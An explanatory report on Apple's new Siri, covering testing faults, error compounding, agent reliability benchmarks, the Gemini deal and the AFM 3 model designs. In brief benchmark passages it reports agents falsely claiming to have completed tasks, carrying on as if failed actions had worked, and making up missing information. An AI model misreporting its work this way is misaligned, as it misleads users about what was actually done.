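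## What was going wrong in testing, and why are such faults hard to remove?

Apple's employees had been trying earlier versions of the new Siri for months before that July beta, and those versions had many faults. Gurman's February article mentioned six:

- Siri did not always process requests properly.
- It could take too long to handle them.
- Testers reported problems with accuracy.
- A bug made Siri cut people off when they spoke too quickly.
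- It had trouble with complex requests that needed longer processing.
- It sometimes handed a request to ChatGPT that it should have been able to handle itself.

Some of these faults probably overlap, since Siri may give an inaccurate answer because it processed the request incorrectly. Gurman gave no figures for how often any of them happened.

In late 2025, internal versions of the new Siri were already so slow that people working on it believed Apple would have to delay it by months. Gurman had mentioned in an earlier newsletter that people testing iOS 26.4 were concerned about Siri's performance. 9to5Mac, which quoted the newsletter, pointed out that the release was still about six months away and that performance could easily improve. Apple presumably expected it to improve, since it kept its March target into January, but slow responses were still among the faults in February.

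### One request, stage by stage

Commands such as "Find the photo, edit it, send it to Ana" were among the features running behind schedule. A voice assistant carries out such a command in several stages, most of which depend on the result of the one before. The table below lists the stages for a typical assistant. Gurman did not report what caused any of the faults, so the last column is inference.

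| Stage | What has to happen | Reported faults that might start here |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Siri turns the sound into words, including the name "Ana" | Inaccuracy |
| Detecting the end of speech | Siri decides that the user has finished and stops listening | Cutting off people who speak quickly |
| Interpretation | Siri splits the sentence into three tasks and works out that "it" means the photo | Misprocessed requests; trouble with complex requests |
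| Choice of model | The software picks a small model, a larger and slower one, or ChatGPT | Needless hand-offs to ChatGPT; slow answers |
| Retrieval | Siri finds the right photo and Ana's contact details | Inaccuracy; slow answers |
| Tool calls | Siri runs the edit and the send actions in the right order, with the right photo and recipient | Trouble with complex requests; slow answers |
| Confirmation | Siri shows the user what it is about to send and waits for approval | None |

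It is surprising that the bug cut off fast speakers. If Siri simply waited for a silence, it should have interrupted slow speakers instead, because they pause more. Perhaps speech recognition fell behind a fast speaker, and the software that decides when to stop listening treated the first few words as the whole request. "Find the photo, edit it" could be mistaken for a whole request because it is a complete sentence. If Siri stopped listening there, Ana would not get her photo even if every later stage worked perfectly.

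The needless hand-offs have at least two plausible explanations. Siri already had a link to ChatGPT, and some part of the software had to estimate whether Apple's own technology could handle a request. That part may have underestimated what Siri could do, but if Apple adjusted it too far the other way, Siri would keep requests and then fail at them. Gurman wrote that Siri "falls back" on ChatGPT, which could also mean that Siri tried first and handed over the request after failing at a later stage. In that case, adjusting the choice of model would not have fixed the underlying fault.

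An outside chatbot is little help with a request that depends on the user's own photos and contacts. In iOS 27, the Siri app uses Siri by default and lets users switch to ChatGPT themselves, according to *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT* (Mendes, 2026).

Gurman reported no fault in the confirmation stage, but it matters because it is the user's last chance to catch an earlier mistake. Sending a photo to the wrong Ana is usually harder to undo than editing the wrong photo.

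### How small errors add up

Suppose that each of the six stages before confirmation works 97 percent of the time. Suppose also that failures are independent, meaning that a failure at one stage makes a failure at another neither more nor less likely. The chance that all six work is then 0.97 multiplied by itself six times:

0.97⁶ ≈ 0.83

About one request in six fails, although each stage would look good in a test of its own. For 95 percent of requests to succeed, each stage has to work about 99.15 percent of the time, because 0.95 is roughly 0.9915⁶. Engineers who had reached 97 percent at every stage would still have to remove more than 70 percent of the remaining errors at each one. (The 97 percent is only an illustration. Apple's real rates are unknown.)

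Longer requests are even more demanding. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be before the chance of completing it falls to a chosen level. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, its chance of a faultless run falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. That chance drops below one half at the 23rd step if the model gets 97 percent of steps right, but not until the 82nd if it gets 99.15 percent right. Small improvements in each step can therefore greatly lengthen the tasks a model is likely to complete, but engineers may see little benefit until they have improved every step.

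Real failures are rarely independent. Background noise or an unusual name can disrupt several stages of the same request. If each stage still averages 97 percent, this clustering raises the overall success rate, because the failures affect fewer requests. The overall rate can range from 82 percent, if no two stages ever fail on the same request, to 97 percent, if all six stages fail on exactly the same requests. The figure of 83 percent is therefore close to the worst case for stages that average 97 percent in use.

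They may not, however, because a stage that does well in a short test can do worse near the end of a long task. Sinha and colleagues showed this with an exercise designed to require no planning and no knowledge beyond a list of words, each with a number attached. They gave language models the list, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time, but within 15 turns even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

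Part of the decline came from the growing length of the conversation, and the rest came from the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong totals in earlier turns, the models made more errors later. The researchers call this self-conditioning, and it makes it harder to recover from a failed request.

The formula also counts every error as fatal, which is too pessimistic because an assistant that notices a failure can try again. For example, if a message won't send because the phone's cellular service is off, the assistant can turn the service on and resend it.

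### Tests of assistants that use tools

That example comes from a test that Apple's own researchers published in August 2024, two months after the company announced the new Siri. *ToolSandbox* (Lu, Holleis and colleagues, 2024) contains 1,032 scenarios built around 34 tools for jobs such as messaging, looking up contacts and setting reminders. Another language model simulated the user. The researchers listed the events that had to happen in each scenario and scored each run out of 100 by how closely it matched them. A run scored zero if the model did something forbidden, such as making up missing information.

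OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, with an average of 73. It scored 88 when a task needed one tool call and 80 when it needed several. It scored only 42 when the researchers withheld a tool the task required, so that the right response was to recognize that the task was impossible.

Some of the other failures could easily have affected the request about Ana. In one run, a search returned several matching places and the model took the first without asking the user which was right. Some of the larger models started two actions at once when one depended on the other, which is like sending the photo before the edit has finished. Lu and colleagues noted that most designs left the model to decide when to ask for confirmation, a problem they did not solve.

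People at Apple had studied these kinds of failure well before the testing problems of 2026. The scores don't measure Siri, though, because none of the 13 models in the results was Apple's and all of them are now old.

ToolSandbox scored how well a model did on average. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, wanted to know whether a model that had succeeded once would succeed again. They introduced a measure called pass^k, the chance that an assistant completes the same task *k* times out of *k*, averaged over all tasks. If it has succeeded in *c* of *n* runs of a task, the estimate for that task is

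C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. In other words, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain no failure.

In the test, a model acted as a customer service agent and had to leave the company's database in the correct state. GPT-4o completed about 61 percent of the retail tasks on average, but its chance of completing the same task in all eight attempts was under 25 percent. If every task had been equally hard, that chance would have been only 0.61⁸, or about 2 percent, so GPT-4o must have been reliable on some tasks and inconsistent or usually unsuccessful on others.

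Yao and colleagues also examined 36 of the agent's failed retail runs. In 55 percent, the agent filled in a wrong detail or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In another 19 percent, it completed only part of a multi-part request.

Wrong details were still a weakness two years later. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) compared repeated runs of the same tasks on a scale where 1 means identical. The sequence of tools scored 0.87, but the details that the models filled in scored only 0.69. So an assistant may choose the "send message" tool every time and still not address the message to the same Ana. (This is a measure of repetition, not correctness, since an assistant can also repeat a mistake.)

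Researchers have also tested AI agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing. For *iOSWorld*, Jang, Woodside and colleagues (2026) built 26 iPhone apps and filled them with an invented user's messages, payments and travel plans. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with a written description of the on-screen controls, completed 52 percent of the 133 tasks. It completed 82 percent of the tasks that involved one app but only 37 percent of those that involved several. With screenshots alone, the same model completed 26 percent of all tasks.

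Siri has an advantage over these agents because app intents let it request an action directly, without finding the right button. That removes some ways to fail, but Siri still has to carry the right information from one app to the next, and tasks involving several apps were the hardest in the test.

By November 2026 the best phone agents were doing considerably better on Android. *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that users install as an ordinary app. It completed an average of 86.5 percent of the 116 tasks in AndroidWorld, a standard test, over three trials. Three rival agents using the same Gemini model completed about 59 to 78 percent, so the software around a model can greatly affect its reliability.

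Coati's score isn't directly comparable with the 52 percent on the iPhone, because AndroidWorld's tasks are short and don't draw on a large store of personal data. Scores can also vary widely on the same test. In *AndroidFlux* (2026), one Qwen model completed 56 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks in one technical setup and 27 in another.

### How a good average can hide unreliable behavior

Two assistants can each carry out 80 percent of requests but differ in how much users can rely on them. The first always succeeds at the same eight requests out of ten and always fails at the other two, so its users soon learn what not to ask. The second has an 80 percent chance of success each time it gets any request, so its users can't fully rely on it for anything. If someone makes the same ten requests five times each, the first assistant gets eight of them right every time. The second can be expected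 to get only about three right all five times, because 0.8⁵ is about 0.33.

The difference matters in deciding what to release, because Apple could leave out a command that always failed. Gurman's sources described features that worked, but not reliably in all cases, which sounds more like the erratic assistant.

Two 2026 studies measured the gap between completing a task once and completing it reliably. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026), an agent based on GPT-5 attempted each of a set of desktop computer tasks ten times. It solved about 78 percent of them at least once, but only about 36 percent all ten times. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 507 office and customer service tasks 20 times each and passed a run only if the model had changed the right records and no others.

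| Study | Model | Average success | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-4o | 61% | Under 25% (8 runs) |
| Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues | GPT-5 | 58% (from a separate set of 3 runs) | About 36% (10 runs) |
| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% (20 runs) |
| Li and colleagues | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% (20 runs) |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% (20 runs) |

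The studies used different tasks and numbers of runs, so only the last three rows can be compared with one another. Claude Opus 5 leads Kimi-K3 by 9 percentage points on average but by 30 when every run has to succeed. Qwen3.8-27B solved 89 percent of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, so a company that showed only the successful runs could make it look excellent.

Newer, more capable models have not solved the problem. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times. Accuracy rose substantially, but reliability improved only a little. Many models also remained sensitive to wording, so "cancel my subscription" might work where "end my plan" failed. The study covered only two sets of tasks, and reliability improved more on the customer service tasks than on the general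 ones.

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tried removing the randomness with which language models choose their words. Of the three smaller models they tested this on, two became more reliable and one became less so. Clearer instructions helped more consistently. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that GPT-5 completed in all three attempts rose from 45 to 58 percent. Real users won't write their requests that carefully. "Find the photo, edit it," for example, doesn't specify which photo or what kind of edit.

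Intermittent faults are also hard to find. If a fault affects 3 percent of requests, a tester who tries ten times has a 74 percent chance of never seeing it. Showing that a fix has worked takes even longer. To be 95 percent confident that a stage works at least 99.15 percent of the time, testers need about 350 runs in a row without a failure, and may have to repeat them whenever engineers change the model. Apple was by then building Google's technology into its models, and its privacy rules limited its use of customers' real data. Even after this testing, Siri AI still had "inconsistent bugs" in November 2026, according to *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026).

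### Speed against accuracy

Many ways to make an assistant more accurate also make it slower. If Siri waits for a longer pause before responding, it will cut fewer people off, but every answer will start later. Asking a question such as "Which Ana?" prevents a mistake but requires another reply from the user. Retries and checks also add time.

Letting a model reason before it answers also helps. Sinha and colleagues found that models that did this were no longer thrown off by their earlier mistakes and could complete far more steps. Without reasoning, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete even four steps of the running total in a single turn, while DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, completed more than 100. But a reasoning model has to produce a lot of extra text first, and someone who has asked Siri to send a photo may not want to wait.

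Testers had found Siri both slow and inaccurate, so trading speed for accuracy, or the reverse, would not be enough. Apple had to improve both, or get better at judging which requests needed extra time.

Ying and colleagues show that this can work with Coati, which uses a small, fast model for simple steps and a larger one for text entry, anything uncertain and switching between apps. This cut the median time for everyday phone tasks by 39 percent compared with using the large model at every step, with a similar success rate. Users can choose a fast, balanced or accurate mode, which changes how confident the small model must be before Coati uses its output. Choosing the model is again the hard part, because a step that looks simple may not be.

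Coati also makes one quick check before it presses a button such as "send" or "pay", to see whether the screen shows everything the user asked for. It also compares the model's claim to have finished with what changed on the phone, which reduced false claims of success by about a third. Li and colleagues found that in about 80 percent of failed runs, on average across the models, the main problem was that the model had not recovered from a tool error, an unmet condition or an unsuccessful search. Sometimes the model carried on as if the action had worked. An assistant that did this with the photo might tell the user that Ana had it when nothing had been sent.

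## What was Linwood, and what did Google supply?

Linwood was the code name of the software that Apple's employees were testing that winter. Gurman's February article gave it only two sentences. He wrote that the new Siri was "built on an entirely new architecture dubbed Linwood" and would rely on Apple Foundation Models (AFM), Apple's own family of AI models, which now incorporated technology from Google's Gemini team. He did not describe the architecture, compare it with the old one or connect it with any of the faults.

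### A code name that changed its meaning

Bloomberg had earlier used the name Linwood for a version of the new Siri that ran on Apple's own models, without Google's. 9to5Mac (2025) quoted an August 2025 article in which Gurman described a "bake-off" inside Apple between Linwood and a rival version called Glenwood, which ran on outside technology.

By November the code names had changed meaning. According to *Apple, Google close in on $1-billion/year AI deal to use Gemini*, a repost of Bloomberg's text, Glenwood was the effort to fix Siri with another company's model. Federighi led it with Mike Rockwell, who had created the Vision Pro headset. Linwood was now the assistant itself, planned for iOS 26.4. Gizmodo's *Apple Will Reportedly Rent Siri a New Brain from Google* shortened this, calling Linwood Apple's name for the Google-powered Siri, which was nearly the reverse of its August meaning.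 In February the name Linwood referred to an architecture.

Apple may have kept the Linwood project and put Google's technology into it after the outside models won the bake-off. That would reconcile the reports, but Bloomberg did not explain the change, so the name Linwood alone does not identify whose model was inside.

### The agreement and its reported terms

In August 2025, Bloomberg reported that Apple had recently approached Google about a custom model for Siri, and that Google had started training one that could run on Apple's servers. Apple had also considered OpenAI and Anthropic. iClarified (2026), summarizing a later report by Gurman, wrote that Anthropic had asked for too much money. OpenAI was hiring away Apple's staff and working on hardware with Jony Ive, Apple's former design chief.

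The best-known figures come from Bloomberg's *Apple Nears Deal to Pay Google $1 Billion a Year for Siri* (November 5, 2025), which cited unnamed people who said Apple was planning to pay about $1 billion a year for a Google model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model with more of them can generally do more but needs more memory. Apple's existing server model had 150 billion, according to the reposted text, so Google's would have been eight times as large.

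According to the same text, Google's model would serve as a "planner", deciding how to carry out a complex task, and as a "summariser", pulling information together into an answer. Apple's own models would still handle some of Siri's other functions. The Google model would run on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system of privacy-protecting servers, and Apple had already set aside hardware for it.

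Apple reportedly saw the arrangement as temporary. Its models team was working on its own 1-trillion-parameter model and hoped to have it ready for consumer use as early as 2026. Apple and Google declined to comment on the report, and the deal was not yet final.

In a joint statement on January 12, 2026, Google and Apple confirmed a multi-year collaboration in which the next Apple Foundation Models would be "based on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology". Apple had concluded "after careful evaluation" that Google's technology was the most capable foundation for those models.

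The statement doesn't include a price or a model size. Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026) noted that the companies had not disclosed the terms, and repeated the $1 billion only as what Apple had been planning to pay. The announcement made the November report more credible, since a deal with Google did follow, but the price and model size it reported could both have changed during the final negotiations.

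Gurman's January reports added internal version numbers. Apple called the model planned for iOS 26.4 "Apple Foundation Models version 10", according to iClarified, and *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* gives version 11 as the model for the chatbot planned for iOS 27. Publicly, Apple calls the models it announced in June the third generation, or AFM 3, and has not matched them to either internal version.

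### The five models Apple announced

Apple published a technical post about AFM 3 on June 8, 2026, the day it announced Siri AI. The post described five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google".

| Model | Size and design | Where it runs | Uses Apple named |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | 3 billion parameters, dense | On the device | General on-device work |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | 20 billion parameters, with 1 to 4 billion active at a time | On Apple's more powerful devices | Expressive voices, more accurate dictation |
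| AFM 3 Cloud | Size not given; Parallel-Track Mixture-of-Experts | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Size not given | Private Cloud Compute, on Apple chips | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Size and design not given | Private Cloud Compute, on Nvidia chips in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning; tasks that need several tools |

Core is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. It is small enough to run on any device that supports Apple Intelligence. During the beta, Apple said Core Advanced could run on the iPhone Air, the iPhone 17 Pro and Pro Max, the Vision Pro with an M5 chip, and newer iPads and Macs with at least 12 gigabytes (GB) of memory.

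Cloud Pro is most relevant to what Google supplied because it runs in Google's data centers. In January, the companies had said Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple devices and Private Cloud Compute. That was still true in June only because Apple had extended Private Cloud Compute to computers in those data centers. According to the November report, Google's model would run on Apple's own servers. Cloud Pro's location is closer to what Gurman had reported for Campo, the chatbot-style Siri.

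### How Core Advanced fits on a phone

A phone's flash storage, which holds apps and photos, is much larger than its working memory (DRAM), which holds whatever is running. Working memory is far faster, so a language model normally has to fit into it whole. Core Advanced is nearly seven times the size of Core and would take up too much working memory, so Apple keeps most of the model in flash storage and loads only the parts that a request needs.

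Those parts are called experts. They are blocks of weights that can be switched on or off as a group, and they specialize to some extent in different kinds of material. Core Advanced has shared experts, which are always active, and routed experts, which are active only when chosen. As Apple describes it, a request goes through these steps:

1. The full model sits in flash storage, and the shared weights stay in working memory.
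2. When a prompt arrives, a small dense block of the model reads it and selects a set of routed experts.
3. The device copies those experts into working memory and joins them to the shared weights. Together they form a small dense model.
4. This small model writes the answer, using the same experts for one token after another.
5. From time to time the model chooses again, and the device swaps in any new experts it needs.

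Choosing experts per prompt is the important difference from an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, which picks new ones for each token and so must keep all of them quickly accessible. Suppose each new selection required a billion weights, stored in 0.25 GB, and the model wrote 20 tokens a second. Replacing those weights for every token would mean reading 5 GB a second from storage, while replacing them every 32 tokens would take about 0.16 GB a second.

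This approach is less flexible, because an answer might begin by summarizing an email and then turn to drafting a reply in French, for which the original experts may be a poor choice. Reselecting experts periodically reduces this problem. Apple does not give the interval, but Julien Simon, who writes about AI, estimated it at about 32 tokens in *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model* (2026). He studied the model on a MacBook Pro by recording what it read from storage and how much memory it used, without opening the model files.

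Apple also fixes in advance how many of the model's parameters are active for each kind of use, so simple tasks can use fewer. In the speech and dictation tests that Apple reported, the model used 1 billion active parameters.

### The memory sum

How much memory this saves depends on how many bits the device uses to store each weight. Eight bits make a byte, so the calculation is:

memory in GB = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

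At 4 bits per weight, all 20 billion parameters take up 10 GB of memory (20 × 4 ÷ 8). On a device with 12 GB, that would leave 2 GB for the operating system and every open app.

| Bits per weight | All 20 billion | 4 billion active | 1 billion active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 GB | 8 GB | 2 GB |
| 4 | 10 GB | 2 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 2 | 5 GB | 1 GB | 0.25 GB |

Apple did not give a bit width for AFM 3, but 2 bits is most likely. In its technical report on the previous generation, Apple (2025) described storing the 3-billion-parameter on-device model at 2 bits per weight. Apple rounded the weights during training so that the model could learn to compensate for the lost precision. It used the same general technique, quantization-aware training, for AFM 3.

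Simon's measurements are consistent with this. He found a 4.95 GB file of experts in storage, or 1.98 bits for each of 20 billion weights. Shortly after a long request, the main model's process held 1.3 gibibytes (about 1.4 GB) of memory, and separate safety models held another 0.7 gibibytes (about 0.75 GB). The main process's figure should be somewhat higher than those in the table, which cover only the active weights. An open model of similar size, built in the usual way, held about 15 gibibytes on the same Mac.

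### Where the technique came from

Apple based Core Advanced on a method that its researchers had published well before the June announcement. In ordinary pruning, engineers permanently remove the less useful parts of a model. The remaining weights must then serve every task, though those that matter for a math problem may not matter for a translation. Hou, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead trained a model to leave out different parts for each prompt, as they describe in *Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models*.

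The cuts fall in the feed-forward layers, which hold a large share of a language model's weights. Such a layer takes an input *X* and computes

F(*X*) = σ(*XW*₁)*W*₂

where *W*₁ and *W*₂ are grids of weights and σ is a fixed function applied to each number in between. Pruning adds a mask *m*, a row of ones and zeros:

F(*X*, *m*) = (σ(*XW*₁) ⊙ *m*)*W*₂

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying position by position. For each zero in the mask, one column of *W*₁ and the matching row of *W*₂ have no effect on the result, so the device doesn't need to load them. If a layer has six positions and the mask is (0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0), only the second and fifth columns and rows are needed. The number of ones is set in advance, which fixes the size of the pruned model.

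A separate, much smaller language model with 302 million parameters chooses the mask. It reads the prompt, scores every position in every layer, and keeps the highest-scoring positions. Hou and colleagues trained this predictor and the main model together, so that the predictor learned which weights were useful while the main model learned to work with whichever weights were selected. For part of the training, they split long texts into chunks and used each chunk to choose the weights for predicting the next. Core Advanced does something similar when it reselects experts partway through an answer.

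In their main experiment, they cut a 9-billion-parameter model down to 3 billion parameters for each prompt. They compared the result with the full model and with an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model trained on nearly twice as much text.

| Test | Ordinary 3B | 9B cut to 3B per prompt | Full 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (average of three tests) | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 31.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
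| Tool planning | 25.2 | 45.4 | 46.5 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general instructions) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 38.6 |

The pruned model recovered almost all of the larger model's advantage on tool planning, the test closest to Siri's work, but much less on general instructions. Starting from a larger model did not always help. A 12-billion-parameter model cut to 3 billion scored slightly higher on coding, at 43.0, but only 37.5 on tool planning.

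The method also cut the time before the first token from 0.85 seconds for the full model to 0.47 seconds for the pruned one, including 0.11 seconds to choose and load the weights. The tests ran on data-center-style graphics processors (GPUs), so the loading time may be different on a phone, which would read the weights from flash storage.

Core Advanced goes well beyond this experiment by switching whole experts instead of single positions, and by using as little as one twentieth of its parameters, compared with between a quarter and a half for Hou and colleagues. The paper makes Apple's design plausible, but it can't show how much quality Core Advanced keeps at its smallest setting.

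### Parallel tracks on the servers

A large server model like AFM 3 Cloud is spread over several chips, which lose time waiting for one another. In the usual arrangement, called tensor parallelism, each chip does part of the work of every layer, and the chips have to combine their results twice per layer. A model with *L* layers therefore needs 2*L* exchanges for each pass.

Apple's 2025 report introduced an alternative, Parallel-Track Mixture-of-Experts, or PT-MoE. It divides the model into several smaller models, called tracks, which run side by side. Each track works through a block of *D* layers independently before the tracks combine their results. For a model with *L* layers, this reduces the number of exchanges from 2*L* to *L*/*D*. With 48 layers and blocks of four, exchanges fall from 96 to 12, a cut of 87.5 percent.

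"Mixture-of-experts" refers to a separate design choice, in which Apple replaced the feed-forward part of every other layer with a set of experts. Every token passes through every track, but only a few chosen experts process it. Each track has its own experts, so choosing among them adds little traffic between chips.

In *Parallel Track Transformers*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested the tracks without the experts. They trained ordinary and eight-track versions of models with 6, 13 and 30 billion parameters. With long blocks of eight layers, the smallest model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 56 to 36 percent. The largest model's score fell only from 63 to 61.5 percent, so the tracks seem to need a certain size before they can run independently for eight layers.

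On eight Nvidia chips, the 30-billion-parameter model's wait for a first token fell by roughly 10 to 25 percent in the measurements that Wang and colleagues list, although their summary gives 15 to 30 percent. The total number of tokens the chips could produce per second rose by as much as 32 percent for some workloads and fell by up to 7 percent for others. The speed gains were proportionally smaller than the large reduction in exchanges because exchanging results is only part of what the chips do.

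Apple built AFM 3 Cloud on PT-MoE with "several key upgrades", which it did not describe but said made training more stable and helped the model recall information from long inputs. Apple's own researchers developed both PT-MoE and the design behind Core Advanced before the Google agreement, so two of the five models have architectures that did not come from Google.

### Is Siri AI "Gemini-powered"?

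Many articles describe the new Siri this way. The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026) stated that "multiple reports confirmed" that Siri AI ran on a custom Gemini model with about 1.2 trillion parameters. Bloomberg reported the same number in November 2025, when Apple still planned to release the new Siri in iOS 26.4. Apple has published no parameter count for any of its three server models, so it has not confirmed that the released system includes a model of that size.

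Apple's executives gave a different account at a technical talk for journalists after the June 8 keynote. According to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*, Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, said that Apple had trained Core, Core Advanced, Cloud and the image model with its own data and "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models".

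Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. The weaker model, or student, learns to imitate the answers of a stronger teacher, and can end up better than if it had trained only on ordinary text. Apple had done this before without Google. For its 2025 device model, it built a larger mixture-of-experts version and used it as the teacher for the last tenth of the small model's training. A distilled model does not need its teacher to answer a request. If distillation were Google's only contribution, Gemini would have helped to make these four models but would not be running when someone used them.

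Federighi was more emphatic, saying that "we use none of the models that Google deploys to their customers" (Miller, 2026, *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI*). He also said that Apple does not use Google's app code or the systems through which Google serves its models, and that Siri's knowledge does not come from Google Search.

This denial rules out Siri passing questions to the same Gemini that anyone can use in Google's app, but not a model that Google made or adapted only for Apple, which is what Bloomberg had reported. The "none" in MacRumors' headline comes from Federighi's remark about how much Apple uses of the Google Assistant, which consists of more than its model.

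The main reason to suspect a closer connection is the January phrase "based on Google's Gemini models", which most naturally suggests that Apple would start from Gemini itself and adapt it. Distillation would also fit the phrase, but only loosely. During the June keynote, according to MacRumors' *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*, Apple said it had developed the models with Google using the technologies behind the Gemini family. This wording is even vaguer, because "technologies" could include training methods, software, chips or weights.

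Apple wrote in its post that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before it specialized them, but it did not say what the foundation was. It may have been a common body of data and methods, or an early model from which Apple derived the others, and Google could have supplied any of these. It is very unlikely to have been one finished set of weights copied into every model, because the models differ in size and design.

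Apple trained AFM 3 on cloud TPUs, which are Google's AI processors, but this is weak evidence that the model is a version of Gemini. The use of TPUs fits the "cloud technology" in the January statement, yet Apple had already trained its 2025 server model on 8,192 of them before the agreement.

Simon found more distinctive evidence in the tokenizer, the component that breaks text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary before a language model reads it. Core Advanced uses the 262,144-token vocabulary of Gemma 3, a Google model that anyone can download. Apple's 2025 models had a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, so Apple evidently took at least this component from Google. The change makes sense for distillation, because a student model that shares its teacher's vocabulary can copy the teacher's probabilities for each next token as well as its finished text. It would make equal sense if Apple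 had started from Google's weights, so the tokenizer isn't evidence for one explanation over the other.

MacStories guessed that Cloud came from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Cloud Pro from Gemini 3.5 Flash and the image model from Google's Nano Banana Pro, and made clear that this was inference. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* states that Apple distilled all five models from Gemini, and quotes Subramanya as calling them "distillation-based, not a wholesale adoption of Gemini". But that phrase is MacRumors' interpretation, not a quotation from Subramanya, and it concerned only four of the models, excluding Cloud Pro.

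### The unexplained model

Subramanya's account of the refinement may not apply to Cloud Pro, because he was describing models that Apple had built for its own chips. He said only that Cloud Pro's quality was "similar to Gemini frontier models", which doesn't explain how one came from the other.

Cloud Pro might be the custom Gemini model from the earlier reports, under Apple's name. It runs in Google's cloud on chips that neither Apple nor Google designed, and Apple reserves it for planning and reasoning, much as Bloomberg had said Google's model would be used. It might instead have developed from the 1-trillion-parameter model that Apple's team was working on in 2025, with Google's help in training. Apple said the whole family of models had a common foundation, which is consistent with both possibilities.

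Companies rent Google's servers for all kinds of software, so running on them does not show whether Google made the software. It also does not mean that Google can read the requests, because Apple applies its own privacy system there.

"Gemini-powered" is therefore acceptable shorthand if it means that Apple used Gemini to build the new Siri, but it could mislead readers into thinking that Google's assistant answers their questions. For the four models that Subramanya described, "trained with Gemini's help" would be more accurate. "Gemini-powered" may be accurate for Cloud Pro, the most capable part of the system, which handles the hardest requests.

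Apple promised more detail in a technical report "later this summer", with updated evaluations and benchmarks. No such report had appeared by early December 2026. The previous generation's report covered the server model's design, the chips used to train it and the amount of text it learned from. The same information about Cloud Pro would answer much of this section's question. In October, Simon noted that for Core Advanced, Apple had not published even a model card, the short description that developers usually release with a model.

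### From Linwood to Siri AI

Nothing public directly links Linwood to the system that Apple released. The name does not appear in the June post or in the published accounts of the executives' talk. Some continuity is still likely. The released system has the abilities Apple had been testing in February, Rockwell was still in charge of Siri, and the software again relied on Apple Foundation Models with Google's technology in them. Apple would have had little reason to discard all that work in the four months before it showed Siri AI.

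But the released assistant also has features that Gurman reported under the name Campo, including a separate app for conversations and a powerful model on Google's servers. Apple may have merged the two projects, or built Campo on top of Linwood and dropped the intermediate release. Without a description of Linwood's contents, outsiders can't tell how much of it survived.

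## How does the new Siri use personal data without exposing it?

In his February article, Gurman suggested that Apple's strict stance on privacy might have slowed the personal-data features, but he did not attribute this to his sources. As background, he quoted remarks Federighi had made to Apple's staff the week before. Federighi said that other companies normally log users' questions on their servers, where the companies can see them and use them to train models. He said Apple kept such data on the device or sent it to servers that protect privacy, and trained its models on licensed material and synthetic data (artificial data made to resemble real data).

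Federighi presented these rules as a strength, and in the quoted remarks he did not blame them for a delay. Gurman was the one who linked them to the late features.

### How privacy rules can slow testing

In its June 2026 post about the AFM 3 models, Apple said it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or on their interactions with its products. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's June 2024 security document about its server system of the same name, also requires the servers to keep no personal data after answering a request, not even in debugging logs.

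If an assistant gives someone the wrong hotel confirmation number, engineers at a company that logs requests can look up the question, see which emails the software found, and work out what went wrong. Apple's engineers can't do that with a customer's request to Private Cloud Compute. They have to recreate the fault, perhaps with an invented mailbox, which is especially difficult if the fault is intermittent. Real mailboxes are also messy in ways that are hard to invent. One might contain two bookings at the same hotel, one of them canceled, plus a forwarded message with somebody else's number.

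This makes Gurman's explanation plausible, but there is little evidence that it accounts for the problems in February. Apple had published its server rules long before it chose March 2026 as a target, so it could have allowed for them in its schedule. Some of the reported faults, such as cutting off people who spoke quickly, have no obvious connection to private data. Web search and image generation seemed closer to release. This could be because they need less personal data, but it could equally be because they need less coordination between apps.

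Apple was also less strict in practice than Federighi's contrast suggests. On February 11, the day of Gurman's report, it updated its terms for the Siri then in use. According to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*, the company stored transcripts of people's requests by default for up to two years and could use them to fine-tune its Siri and speech recognition models. It filed the transcripts under a changing random identifier, not the user's account. Apple therefore had many real requests to study, but they came from people using the old Siri.

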